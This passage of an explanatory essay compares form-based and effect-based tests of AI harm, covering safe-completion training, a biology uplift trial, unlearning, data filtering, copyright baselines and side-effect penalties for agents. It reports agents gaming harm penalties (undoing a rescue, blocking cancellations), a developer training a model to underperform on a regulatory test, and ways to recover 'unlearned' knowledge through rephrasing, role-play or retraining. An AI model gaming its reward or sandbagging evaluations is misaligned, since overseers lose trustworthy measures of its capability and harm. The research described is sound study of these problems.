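Training favours the general explanation however the user worded the request. But if the safety grader mistakenly gave the full instructions 0.7, their reward would be 0.7 and training would favour them. This is the same weakness as in the magazine example, where an agent exploited a bad measure of harm.

OpenAI compared the two methods on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5, trained with safe completions, gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points on malicious ones. GPT-5's safe answers were also more helpful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a risk of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

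GPT-5 is newer and more capable than o3, so these gains may have other causes. OpenAI also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method, and the benefits in this fairer comparison were smaller. Outside reviewers, using their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of answers safe with the new method and 87% with the old one. They found the new method's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old method's in 30%. On malicious requests for help with crime, the new method did slightly worse on safety by OpenAI's own grading, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly less serious.

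Safe completions bring the rule much closer to a test of substitution, because the rule now depends on what an answer would let someone do. But the evidence still consists of ratings of the text. Nobody tried to use the answers, and most reviewers probably couldn't tell whether a technical answer would work. A grader that reads one reply at a time can also miss individually harmless answers that add up to a harmful one.

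Later research has mostly continued in this direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe and informative answers, but its own method keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

### Passing a biology test and working in a laboratory

By 2025 the leading models outscored human experts on written biology tests, including questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. If these scores measured uplift, access to the models should have made beginners much better at laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial.

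The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the extra filters for dangerous content switched off. After four hours of training in using language models, everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025.

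The participants had five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. This was a modified virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

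Almost nobody finished, with or without AI.

| Completion of the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The percentages represent five people who succeeded in the internet group and four in the AI group, so the difference isn't meaningful. The trial also can't rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

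The other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

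The participants' records help explain the gap between written tests and laboratory work. Models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the assembly task they often supplied wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have noticed but a beginner usually can't. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Participants may also have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine.

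The written tests have some use, since a model that knew no biology could hardly have helped. But they measure what a model can tell an expert who asks precise questions in technical language. A beginner has to work out what to ask, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

The trial is weak evidence about today's models. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and every model they used is now more than a year old. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles the AI group faced. People have also had more practice with AI since then. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

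Other features of the trial could make the estimate too high or too low. The researchers supplied the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. But a determined attacker could work for more than eight weeks and more than four hours a day. The average result for 153 volunteers is also weak evidence about the rare person who has both unusual talent and a wish to do harm.

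### No longer knowing and no longer saying

If a model contained no dangerous knowledge, its developer wouldn't need to worry about how people worded their requests. Retraining a large model without the dangerous material is expensive, so researchers have developed *unlearning*, which changes a finished model to remove particular knowledge. They usually test this by asking the model questions about the subject. Wrong answers may mean that the knowledge is gone, or that the model still contains it but no longer includes it in its answers.

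Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference precisely. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, and a developer makes it unlearn the date. If the knowledge has really gone, the model's weights should be no different from what they would have been if the true date were 1949. Otherwise, someone could in principle work out the date from the weights. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the original weights and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Complete removal requires

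*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed an experiment. They made a model unlearn a set of facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If the model had lost the remaining facts, it should still have failed the test, because the retraining gave it no way to work them out.

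Instead, the retrained models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy with every unlearning method tested, provided the unlearning had left their other abilities largely intact. The questions were multiple choice, so guessing would account for some of this, but far less than 88%. The methods had mostly taught the models not to answer, and retraining them on some of the facts led them to answer questions about the others too.

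An attacker may not need to retrain the model on the forbidden subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024) report in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that rephrasing a question, or putting five example questions and answers before it, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the lost performance.

Research from 2026 suggests the problem remains. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that a model that passes a standard test may still reveal the information when a user rewords the question or asks it to play a role. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests models by adding related facts to the prompt, as someone with some knowledge of a dangerous field might do to learn more. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examines models' internal activity after unlearning with three different methods. With each method, the model stopped giving the answer,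 but the researchers could still recover it from that activity.

The unlearning method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted retraining better than several earlier methods, but less well than a model trained from scratch without the data. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), treats it as an open question whether current methods remove knowledge or only suppress it.

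Keeping the material out of training is more reliable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several fairly small models after filtering out documents related to biological weapons. Their stricter filter tested only form, dropping any document that contained at least two terms from a list. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A second version used a trained classifier to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used in training.

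The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect lasted through 10,000 steps of further training on text about such threats, whereas people can usually undo other safeguards within a few hundred steps. Crude filtering worked here because documents about dangerous viruses almost always use the field's vocabulary. The filter surely removed many harmless biology papers too, but that does less damage than refusing a biologist's question, because the model can learn general science from other documents.

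Even so, the filtered models could use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues put it into the prompt, as a search tool would. An attacker who can find the right papers but not understand them might therefore still get help. None of the defences the researchers tested held up against an attacker who both supplied the information in the prompt and trained the model further.

### Hacking skill without hacking data

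Removing a skill is harder than removing facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the company's earlier model K3 with much more training. Moonshot first offered the model through its own services and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't withdraw the model or control how they use it. To limit misuse, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the additional training.

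Moonshot also trained a version without this removal, so the two can be compared to see what the removal achieved. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company tested both versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to write an attack that lets it run any program on the target. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

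| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the cyberattack material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about 48 points of the 57-point improvement over K3, so most of the new hacking ability must have come from the rest of the training. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, and a model that gets better at understanding complicated programs also gets better at finding ways to break them.

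Moonshot produced these figures with its own test. They don't show that filtering is useless for preventing hacking, because K3 had already learned from a huge collection of text before Moonshot removed anything, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. But O'Brien's models had to lack a particular body of knowledge. Moonshot wanted a model that was excellent at programming but couldn't hack, and the two skills overlap too much for a filter on subject matter to separate them.

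A test of refusals would have missed this. British and American government evaluators had tested the older K3, and their findings, published by the US standards agency NIST, show that refusals can be a poor guide to capability. K3's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks, so it would have done badly on a refusal test, but it was much less capable than the leading models. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

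### The case for cheap tests

The main argument for judging text is that running a trial instead is often impractical. Hong and colleagues' participants attended an average of 37 sessions, about 22,600 hours of paid laboratory time in total. The results came out six months after the trial ended, when newer models were available. Souly and colleagues could run and grade a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 of their questions in about 15 minutes, for less than a dollar. A developer can repeat a test like that for every new version of a model and run a similar grader on live answers before users see them, neither of which is possible with a trial.

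Some trials would also be unethical, such as asking volunteers to make a dangerous virus to see whether an AI helps. Hong and colleagues used a safe substitute for this reason, so their trial was a proxy too, though a much closer one than a written exam. Publishing detailed results can help attackers, so the researchers had an advisory board assess that risk.

A cheap test is most useful when its result can settle the question. If a model does badly on a biology exam, and retraining doesn't bring the knowledge back, the model is unlikely to give a beginner much help with biology, and a laboratory trial would probably be a waste of money. But Hong and colleagues' results show that a high score doesn't establish that a model would give a beginner much help. A sudden rise in refusals of harmless questions is also a good reason to look for a fault in a new version, even if the software that counts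 refusals gets a few wrong.

The argument from cost is also much stronger for biology than for hacking. A model can attempt a cyberattack by itself on an isolated computer, without volunteers or a laboratory, and testers can see whether the attack worked. The tests of Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro measured the models' hacking ability this way, so developers have little excuse for judging hacking risk by refusals alone.

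## Compared with what should harm be measured?

Anyone who claims that one thing has replaced another is comparing the actual world with an imagined one, called the *baseline*. The choice of baseline can determine the conclusion. In the laboratory trial of AI help, the comparison group had the internet but no AI. If the researchers had given that group only a textbook, the same models would probably have looked more useful.

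In the copyright case *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California wrote that market dilution should be measured against a world where language models exist but developers haven't trained them on copyrighted books. He rejected a comparison with a world without language models. A model trained only on books whose copyright has expired might still produce large numbers of competing novels. Authors would lose some sales to it even if no developer had copied their work, so those losses don't result from the copying.

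### How the baseline changes the loss

Suppose a romance novelist now sells 9,000 books a year. The table uses invented figures to show how much she has lost under three baselines.

| Imagined alternative | Books she would sell | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds language models | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Developers train only on books that are free to use | 9,300 | 300 |
| Developers train on every book except hers | 9,000 | 0 |

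With Chhabria's baseline, in the second row, the author has lost 300 sales, because she would have lost the other 700 anyway. But if models that had never learned from copyrighted books wrote so badly that nobody bought their novels, she would sell almost 10,000 books in that world too, and nearly the whole loss would count. Chhabria expected such models to be much worse than models trained on those books, because models improve with more text and there was evidence that books in particular help them write at length. Nobody has measured how many sales authors would lose to models trained without copyrighted books.

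The third baseline fits the idea that an author has rights only in her own books, but using it would clear almost every developer. The concern with widespread copying in *Campbell* supports Chhabria's choice.

His baseline isolates how much the copying added to the competition, but it doesn't describe what would happen if authors won. If developers bought licences, as Chhabria expected, the models would be just as good and the novelist would still sell 9,000 books.

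### Would a model that never saw the book write the same thing?

The same kind of comparison can apply to a single output. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed *near access-freeness*, a mathematical test that compares a model with a "safe" model that had no access to a particular copyrighted work. A developer could make a safe model by retraining without the work, or by training only on material that predates it.

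Let *p*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the real model answers prompt *x* with *y*, and let safe(*y*|*x*) be the same probability for the model that never saw work *C*. The real model is near access-free, with a limit of *k* bits, if for every copyrighted work, prompt and answer

*p*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(*y*|*x*).

If *k* is 1, an answer can be at most twice as likely as it would be from the safe model. If *k* is 0, the two models must behave identically.

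A limit on the chance of copying follows directly. Let *V* be the set of all answers substantially similar to *C*. The chance that the real model copies *C* is the sum of *p*(*y*|*x*) over every answer in *V*. Each term is at most 2ᵏ times the matching term for the safe model, so the same is true of the sums:

*p*(*V*|*x*) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe(*V*|*x*).

The safe model could reproduce a long passage only by luck, so the right-hand side is normally tiny.

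Vyas and colleagues also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two so that no work appears in both halves, and trains a model on each half. For every possible answer, the developer takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose novel A is in one half and novel B in the other. On a certain prompt, each model reproduces a passage from the novel in its half 1% of the time and a passage from the other novel about once in a trillion times. Both models assign the same probability to every other output.

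| Answer | Model 1 (saw A) | Model 2 (saw B) | Lower of the two | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage from A | 1% | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a trillion |
| Passage from B | 1 in a trillion | 1% | 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a trillion |
| Anything else | 99% | 99% | 99% | about 100% |

Scaling up divides each probability by 0.99, so the combined model is at most about 1.01 times as likely to give any answer as either model is. That makes *k* about 0.015 bits. Model 2 is the safe model for novel A, so the combined model recites A with a probability of at most about 1.01 in a trillion, compared with one in a hundred for Model 1.

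The test is applied to one work at a time, so a model can pass if it has learned a novelist's style from many books without depending on any one of them. Vyas and colleagues intended this, because they hold that copyright doesn't cover style. They also accept that a model may copy a passage if the user pastes it into the prompt and asks for it back, since the safe model would do the same. Near access-freeness therefore limits outputs that are too similar to a protected work, but not new works that take an author's readers.

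### Where near access-freeness fails

*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2023) argues that tests of this kind are both too strict and too lenient for copyright law.

Tests that compare a model with one that never saw a protected work are too strict, because the law lets people learn from such works. Suppose only one newspaper reports the result of a council vote. A model that never saw the article will rarely give the right result, so a near access-free model must rarely give it either, even though anyone may repeat a fact. The same problem affects ideas and parodies.

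They are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. A model trained on Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince, but not on the Lynn Goldsmith photograph behind them, could still learn Goldsmith's expression. Its output could then infringe her copyright, so the model would not be safe in any useful sense. Vyas and colleagues recommend leaving out closely related works together, but for a famous photograph or novel, the developer would have to find every excerpt, adaptation and imitation.

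In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Aloni Cohen proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word, for example through repeated prompts. Suppose a safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1 at random, and a real model answers with the next binary digit of a stored novel. The real model is exactly twice as likely as the safe model to give the correct digit, so *k* is only 1 for each answer, but a user who asks for every digit gets the entire novel.

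A single prompt can also be enough, even if it quotes nothing. Suppose a user describes the ideas in novel A so precisely that Model 1 recites the passage every time. Model 1 then gives every other answer a probability of zero, so the lower of the two models' probabilities is zero for everything except the passage. After scaling, the combined model also recites the passage every time. The method of Vyas and colleagues lets *k* depend on the prompt, and here *k* rises to about 40 bits. Multiplying the one-in-a-trillion chance by 2⁴⁰, which is about a trillion, raises the limit on copying to 100%.

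Cohen built these examples to be as bad as possible, and accepts that near access-freeness may often work in practice. Cohen also describes some experimental evidence of weakness, from a study by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi. They repeatedly prompted a protected image model with a picture's original caption and kept the closest result, which raised their success rate from 0.40% to 13.64%, although the version they tested differed from the original method.

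Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann make a simpler, legal criticism, which Cohen quotes and accepts. It's no defence to say you would have copied the work from somewhere else, so a company whose model reproduces a passage can't escape liability by proving that a safe model might have done so too. At most, the method makes such outputs rare.

### Adding the user to the comparison

Cohen proposes a baseline in which the same user, with the same knowledge and habits, uses a model trained without a particular work or anything derived from it. The user is *β-blameless* if, whichever copyrighted work the developer leaves out, the user's chance of producing something substantially similar to that work, or to any other work missing from the training data, is at most β. A training method is *clean* if every β-blameless user has at most a chance κ of copying any protected work with the real model. The guarantee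 covers the user's final product, so collecting a novel one digit at a time would count as copying.

A developer can achieve this with *differential privacy*, which adds randomness to training so that including or leaving out one item changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε. (The full definition allows a small extra error, set to zero here.) The data must also be "golden", meaning that no copyrighted work's expression appears in more than one item. It could contain the *Abbey Road* album cover or a parody of it, but not both. If *N* is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data, the guarantee is

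κ = (*e*^ε × *N* + 1) × β.

With ε at 5 and *N* at 200,000, the limit on a user's risk is about 30 million times β. Someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user might achieve something between one in a million and one in a billion, so this is just about possible. A bestselling novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is far out of reach. (The paper's own examples are less demanding, but they don't follow from its formula.)

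This approach fixes the problem with repeated prompts, but it handles indirect copies only if someone has already cleaned the data. Cohen thinks such cleaning is hopeless for the enormous collections used to train general models, though feasible for tens of thousands of items. Users also can't check their own β, and neither can anyone else.

Cohen also suggests a simpler rule, under which the provider pays for an infringing output if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts can check this by examining the data, without reconstructing what the user was thinking. The theory behind the rule still requires differential privacy and golden data, so if a provider used neither, the rule would be a convenient convention with no mathematical guarantee.

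### Could the output exist without the work?

Liang and Lu use a stricter baseline. Their definition of infringement depends on whether a model could have generated the output at all without a particular work. They represent each work as a point in space, and a generator turns a set of works into everything it can produce from them. The generator can always reproduce the works it started with, adding works never reduces what it can produce, and running it on its own output adds nothing new.

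Suppose four novels sit at 1, 4, 6 and 9 on a scale of bleakness, and the generator can produce anything between two existing works. With all four, it can cover the range from 1 to 9. Without the novel at 9, it can't go above 6, so anything above 6 infringes that novel. Anything below 4 infringes the novel at 1 for the same reason. Only outputs between 4 and 6, a quarter of the range, are permitted.

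Now suppose someone publishes an infringing novel at 8 and developers add it to the training data. Even without the novel at 9, the generator can now reach 8, so the permitted range grows to half the total. Liang and Lu prove that adding an infringing work always enlarges what is permitted. If enforcement comes late, past infringements will already have made some otherwise infringing works lawful.

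Their main result is that the permitted share approaches 100% as the number of works grows, provided that extremely unusual works are exponentially rare and new works spread out in every direction. This holds for generators that can blend any two of their outputs, with a further condition that rules out sudden jumps. As works accumulate, nearly every output can be reached in several ways, so no single work is essential to it and the rule restricts almost nothing.

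The rule can still matter if extreme works keep appearing, as they do under the "heavy-tailed" distributions that economists use to describe superstars. Suppose novels now run from 0 to 1,000 on the scale, with the second-bleakest at 600. Without the bleakest novel, the range would shrink by 40%, however many other novels score below 600.

Liang and Lu suggest that literary fiction may resemble the heavy-tailed case and that genre fiction may not. If so, their test would give romance writers very little protection, although the sales studies found their best evidence of falling revenue per book in self-published genre fiction. An AI-generated novel can take a romance writer's readers without depending on any of her books.

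The result also depends on how many works the test removes at once. If one author wrote the novels at 6 and 9 in the original example, the generator can't go above 4 once both are removed. Everything above 4 then infringes the pair, though removing the novel at 6 alone would have made no difference. Liang and Lu allow for such groups, which could be an author's whole catalogue or the books in a class action. Chhabria's baseline removes every copyrighted book.

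A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. "Could not have been generated" therefore needs a threshold, and Liang and Lu's model doesn't provide one.

### The limits of attribution

A direct way to apply their test is to retrain a model without each work in turn, but that would take far too much computation. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, found a method for image generators that takes less. They trained many component models on different parts of the data and averaged the models' predictions. To see what a picture would have looked like without a certain artist's work, they dropped every component trained on that work and regenerated the picture with the same random noise. They divided the data so that dropping one artist never removed another completely.

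They repeated this for every image, person or artist in the training data and recorded the largest change in the picture. Across 24 such systems, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the largest change shrank as the training data grew. It also shrank with more data when they retrained more than a thousand ordinary models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits. In a test with black-and-white digits, 14 of 3,731 generated images stayed exactly the same whichever item was missing.

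Dai and Gifford also show that resemblance can be a misleading sign of which works a picture depends on. A system trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *Man in Prayer*, a fifteenth-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the picture significantly. A system trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was Thomas Jones's *View of Castel Gandolfo*, but removing all of Jones's works left it largely unchanged.

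These results fit Liang and Lu's case in which the rule restricts nothing. Some commercial image generators train on about a billion images, so a test that removes one artist's work at a time might detect almost no infringement.

There are exceptions. Even very large image models produce near-identical copies of training images at a rate of about one in a million, and a language model that can recite *Harry Potter* must have seen the text somewhere. Dai and Gifford also stress that they tested only the removal of one unit at a time. Larger groups may have more influence, though they found that removing a fixed 1/96 of the data also had less effect in larger collections.

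Dai and Gifford suggest that their finding refutes access, which a copyright owner must normally show. This seems mistaken, because a company that trained on a picture had access to it even if the output would have been the same without it. The study does support Sag's argument that market dilution is a collective harm. It does not rebut Chhabria's baseline, which removes all the copyrighted works together.

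Attribution is also a problem for proposals to pay creators according to what they contribute. *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026) compares several methods of finding the training images that most influenced a generated image. Almost no two methods shared more than 35% of their top-ranked images. One of them might still be right, but an artist's income would depend heavily on which method the company used.

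### Baselines for AI agents

Designers of AI agents face a similar choice if they subtract harm from an agent's reward, as in the magazine example, because they have to decide what counts as a change for the worse. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate this choice from the question of how to measure the change. At each step, the agent receives

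*r* − *w* × *d*(*s*; *s*′)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, *s*′ is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and *w* sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Krakovna and colleagues propose a measure called *relative reachability*. It measures how much harder each possible state of the world is to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and averages the losses. If an agent breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states and so brings a larger penalty. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, imposes the full penalty for the first vase and gives the agent no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

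*Attainable utility preservation*, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), is based on other goals instead of other states. It penalises the agent for any increase or decrease in how well it could achieve each goal in a set. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that this penalty makes agents behave cautiously while still doing their task, even when the goals are randomly generated. With either measure, the designer doesn't have to list every kind of damage in advance.

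A good measure can still give bad results if its baseline is poor. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with agents in small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which stops the person from eating. Similarly, a magazine that penalised its agent for any change from last month's subscriber list would give the agent a reason to stop customers from cancelling.

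The designer could instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the agent's task might be to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so a measure that counts every difference treats the intact vase as a lasting departure from the baseline.

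Suppose an agent earns 10 points for rescuing the vase and loses 1 for each later step that the vase stays intact. If it leaves the vase safe for twenty steps, it ends with −10 points. If it collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt after one step, it ends with about 9, so the penalty gives it an incentive to undo the rescue.

To avoid this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Once the vase is safe, it stays safe if the agent does nothing, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. But this baseline can miss delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and waits, the vase breaks later, when skipping the latest action would not have saved it. The researchers therefore run both versions forward with the agent idle and compare the results. With this correction, relative reachability and attainable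 utility preservation both avoided the bad behaviour in their tests.

Krakovna and colleagues don't claim a complete solution, and these grid worlds are tiny. The method also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true of every job. If a program is driving a car round a bend, the baseline of doing nothing includes a crash. Attainable utility preservation, which counts gains in ability as well as losses, would penalise the program for steering safely.

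## When is a test of form the better choice, and can the two be combined?

A test of form needs no baseline. A judge deciding whether a new romance copies Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* can compare the two books without estimating how many copies Quinn would have sold if AI models had been different.

A test of form also helps the writer of the new romance. Before she publishes, she can compare her characters and scenes with Quinn's and change anything that is too close. She can't find out in advance how many of Quinn's readers will buy her book instead, because that depends on its price, its cover and what else comes out that month, so under a test of substitution she would learn whether her book was lawful only after selling it.

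She would also do worse under that test the better she wrote, because a better romance would take more of Quinn's readers. The main objection to market dilution is that a rule against taking customers falls hardest on the products customers prefer. This is also why programmers are allowed to copy what a rival's software does.

Tests of form are also usually easier to run. A matching filter can check every answer a model gives, whereas a laboratory trial of uplift takes months.

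### Deciding beforehand or afterwards

Lawmakers can decide what a law requires before anyone acts, or leave judges to decide afterwards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) calls the first kind of law a rule and the second a standard. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a law against driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard, because a judge decides what counts as unreasonable when considering a particular driver.

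Rules take more work to write, since someone has to decide the right limit in advance. Standards take more work to use, because each driver has to guess what a judge would think, and each judge has to work out the answer again. A rule is therefore worth writing when the same question comes up often.

Suppose a government wants to stop companies from releasing AI models that help beginners make dangerous chemicals. It can spend $1 million on a detailed rule, or forbid "unreasonably dangerous" models and let judges decide which models qualify. The table compares the total costs, using invented figures and assuming that one company in ten ends up in court.

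| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the details in advance | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Legal advice for each company | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Each lawsuit | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Total for 20 companies | $1,040,000 | $440,000 |
| Total for 1,000 companies | $3,000,000 | $22,000,000 |

The two cost the same at 50 companies. With fewer, the government would be paying to answer questions that hardly anyone asks.

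Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules written in advance. But a judge who decides later can use evidence that didn't exist when lawmakers would have written the rule, which is a serious advantage when the technology changes every few months. People who want to evade a published rule can also see exactly where its gaps are.

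Tests of form and tests of substitution can each be written as a rule or a standard. Substantial similarity tests form, but it is a standard, because judges decide each case separately and refuse to set a percentage. A regulator could write a test of effect as a rule, for example by banning any model that doubles the share of beginners who complete a certain laboratory exercise. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) makes a related distinction between how detailed a law is and when lawmakers supply the detail.

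The argument from advance notice therefore supports rules, and it favours tests of form only because an output's features are usually easier to write down and check than its effects. A vague test of form also gives little notice. For instance, nobody can yet tell a publisher how long an AI summary of *A Game of Thrones* may be.

### Gaming a measure of effect

People can also game a rule about effects. If a regulator adopted the rule about the laboratory exercise, a developer could train its model to do badly on that exercise, recruit volunteers who seldom ask an AI for help, or give the comparison group an unusually good textbook. Any of these would lower the measured uplift without making the model less dangerous.

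In a dispute over lost sales, both sides have a motive to distort the figures. An author can stop advertising before the period the judge will examine, or choose an exceptionally good year as the baseline. A developer can measure sales too soon after releasing a model, as Meta's expert did in *Kadrey*, although nothing suggests bad faith in that case.

Play counts can also be faked. Most streams of AI-generated tracks on Deezer were fraudulent, so a judge who used raw play counts to measure how many listeners had switched to AI music would mostly have been counting fake plays.

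Such distortion is also hard for outsiders to detect, because sales records and trial data usually belong to one of the parties. By contrast, anyone who has the two texts can repeat a comparison of their wording.

### The doctrine of equivalents

Patent law has combined tests of form and effect since the 1850s. A patent contains *claims*, sentences that define the invention by listing its elements. A product that has every element infringes the patent. Under the *doctrine of equivalents*, a product can also infringe if it replaces an element with something that does the same job.

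The modern version of the doctrine comes from the US Supreme Court's *Graver Tank & Mfg. Co. v. Linde Air Products Co* (1950). Linde owned a patent on a flux, a material used in electric welding. The claims covered a mixture of calcium fluoride and a silicate of an "alkaline earth metal", a group that includes calcium and magnesium. Linde's own flux contained calcium and magnesium silicates. A rival product, Lincolnweld, used manganese instead of magnesium. Manganese isn't an alkaline earth metal, so Lincolnweld fell outside the wording of the claims, but it worked identically and produced the same kind and quality of weld.

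The Court held that Lincolnweld infringed. It explained that a product is equivalent if it does essentially the same job as the patented one, in much the same way and with the same result. Chemists had testified that the two metals behaved alike in many reactions, an earlier patent had already described manganese silicate in welding fluxes, and nothing showed that Lincolnweld came from independent research. Reading the claims literally would have encouraged an "unscrupulous copyist" to make a trivial change and avoid liability.

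This isn't a pure test of substitution, because the product must also work in the same way. A glue that joined steel as well as a weld does might take all of Linde's customers, but it wouldn't infringe because it works differently. The doctrine can also help a defendant. If a device matches the words of a claim but works on a substantially different principle, a judge may find that it doesn't infringe.

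Justice Hugo Black's dissent is still the best statement of the doctrine's drawbacks. The inventors had tested manganese silicate and written claims that covered it, but the Court had already struck those claims down as too broad. A competitor who read the surviving claims would reasonably have concluded that manganese was free to use. Black complained that businesses would now have to predict how far a judge with little technical knowledge would stretch a patent's wording. He preferred a procedure Congress had already created, which let the Patent Office correct a badly written claim but barred the owner from suing over what competitors had done before the correction.

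The doctrine was expensive to apply, too. The trial took about three weeks, and the judge visited laboratories to watch demonstrations of welding.

The US Supreme Court gave more weight to Black's concern about notice in *Warner-Jenkinson Company, Inc. v. Hilton Davis Chemical Co* (1997). Hilton Davis had patented a process for purifying dye by filtering it at a pH of about 6 to 9 (lower numbers are more acidic). Warner-Jenkinson developed a similar process that ran at a pH of 5, and learned of the patent only after it had started using the process commercially. A jury decided that the two processes were equivalent.

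The justices unanimously kept the doctrine but agreed that it had "taken on a life of its own", and they limited it in two ways. Judges must look for an equivalent to each element of a claim, instead of asking whether the products are equivalent overall, and must not stretch any element so far that it loses its meaning.

The Court also told judges to consider how the claim came to be written. Hilton Davis's inventors had added the pH range while applying for the patent. They chose the upper limit of 9 to avoid an earlier patent on a process that ran above it, but the record didn't explain the lower limit of 6. The Court held that a patent owner must give a good reason for such a change or lose the right to claim equivalents for that element. It sent the case back so that a lower court could look for the reason for the lower limit.

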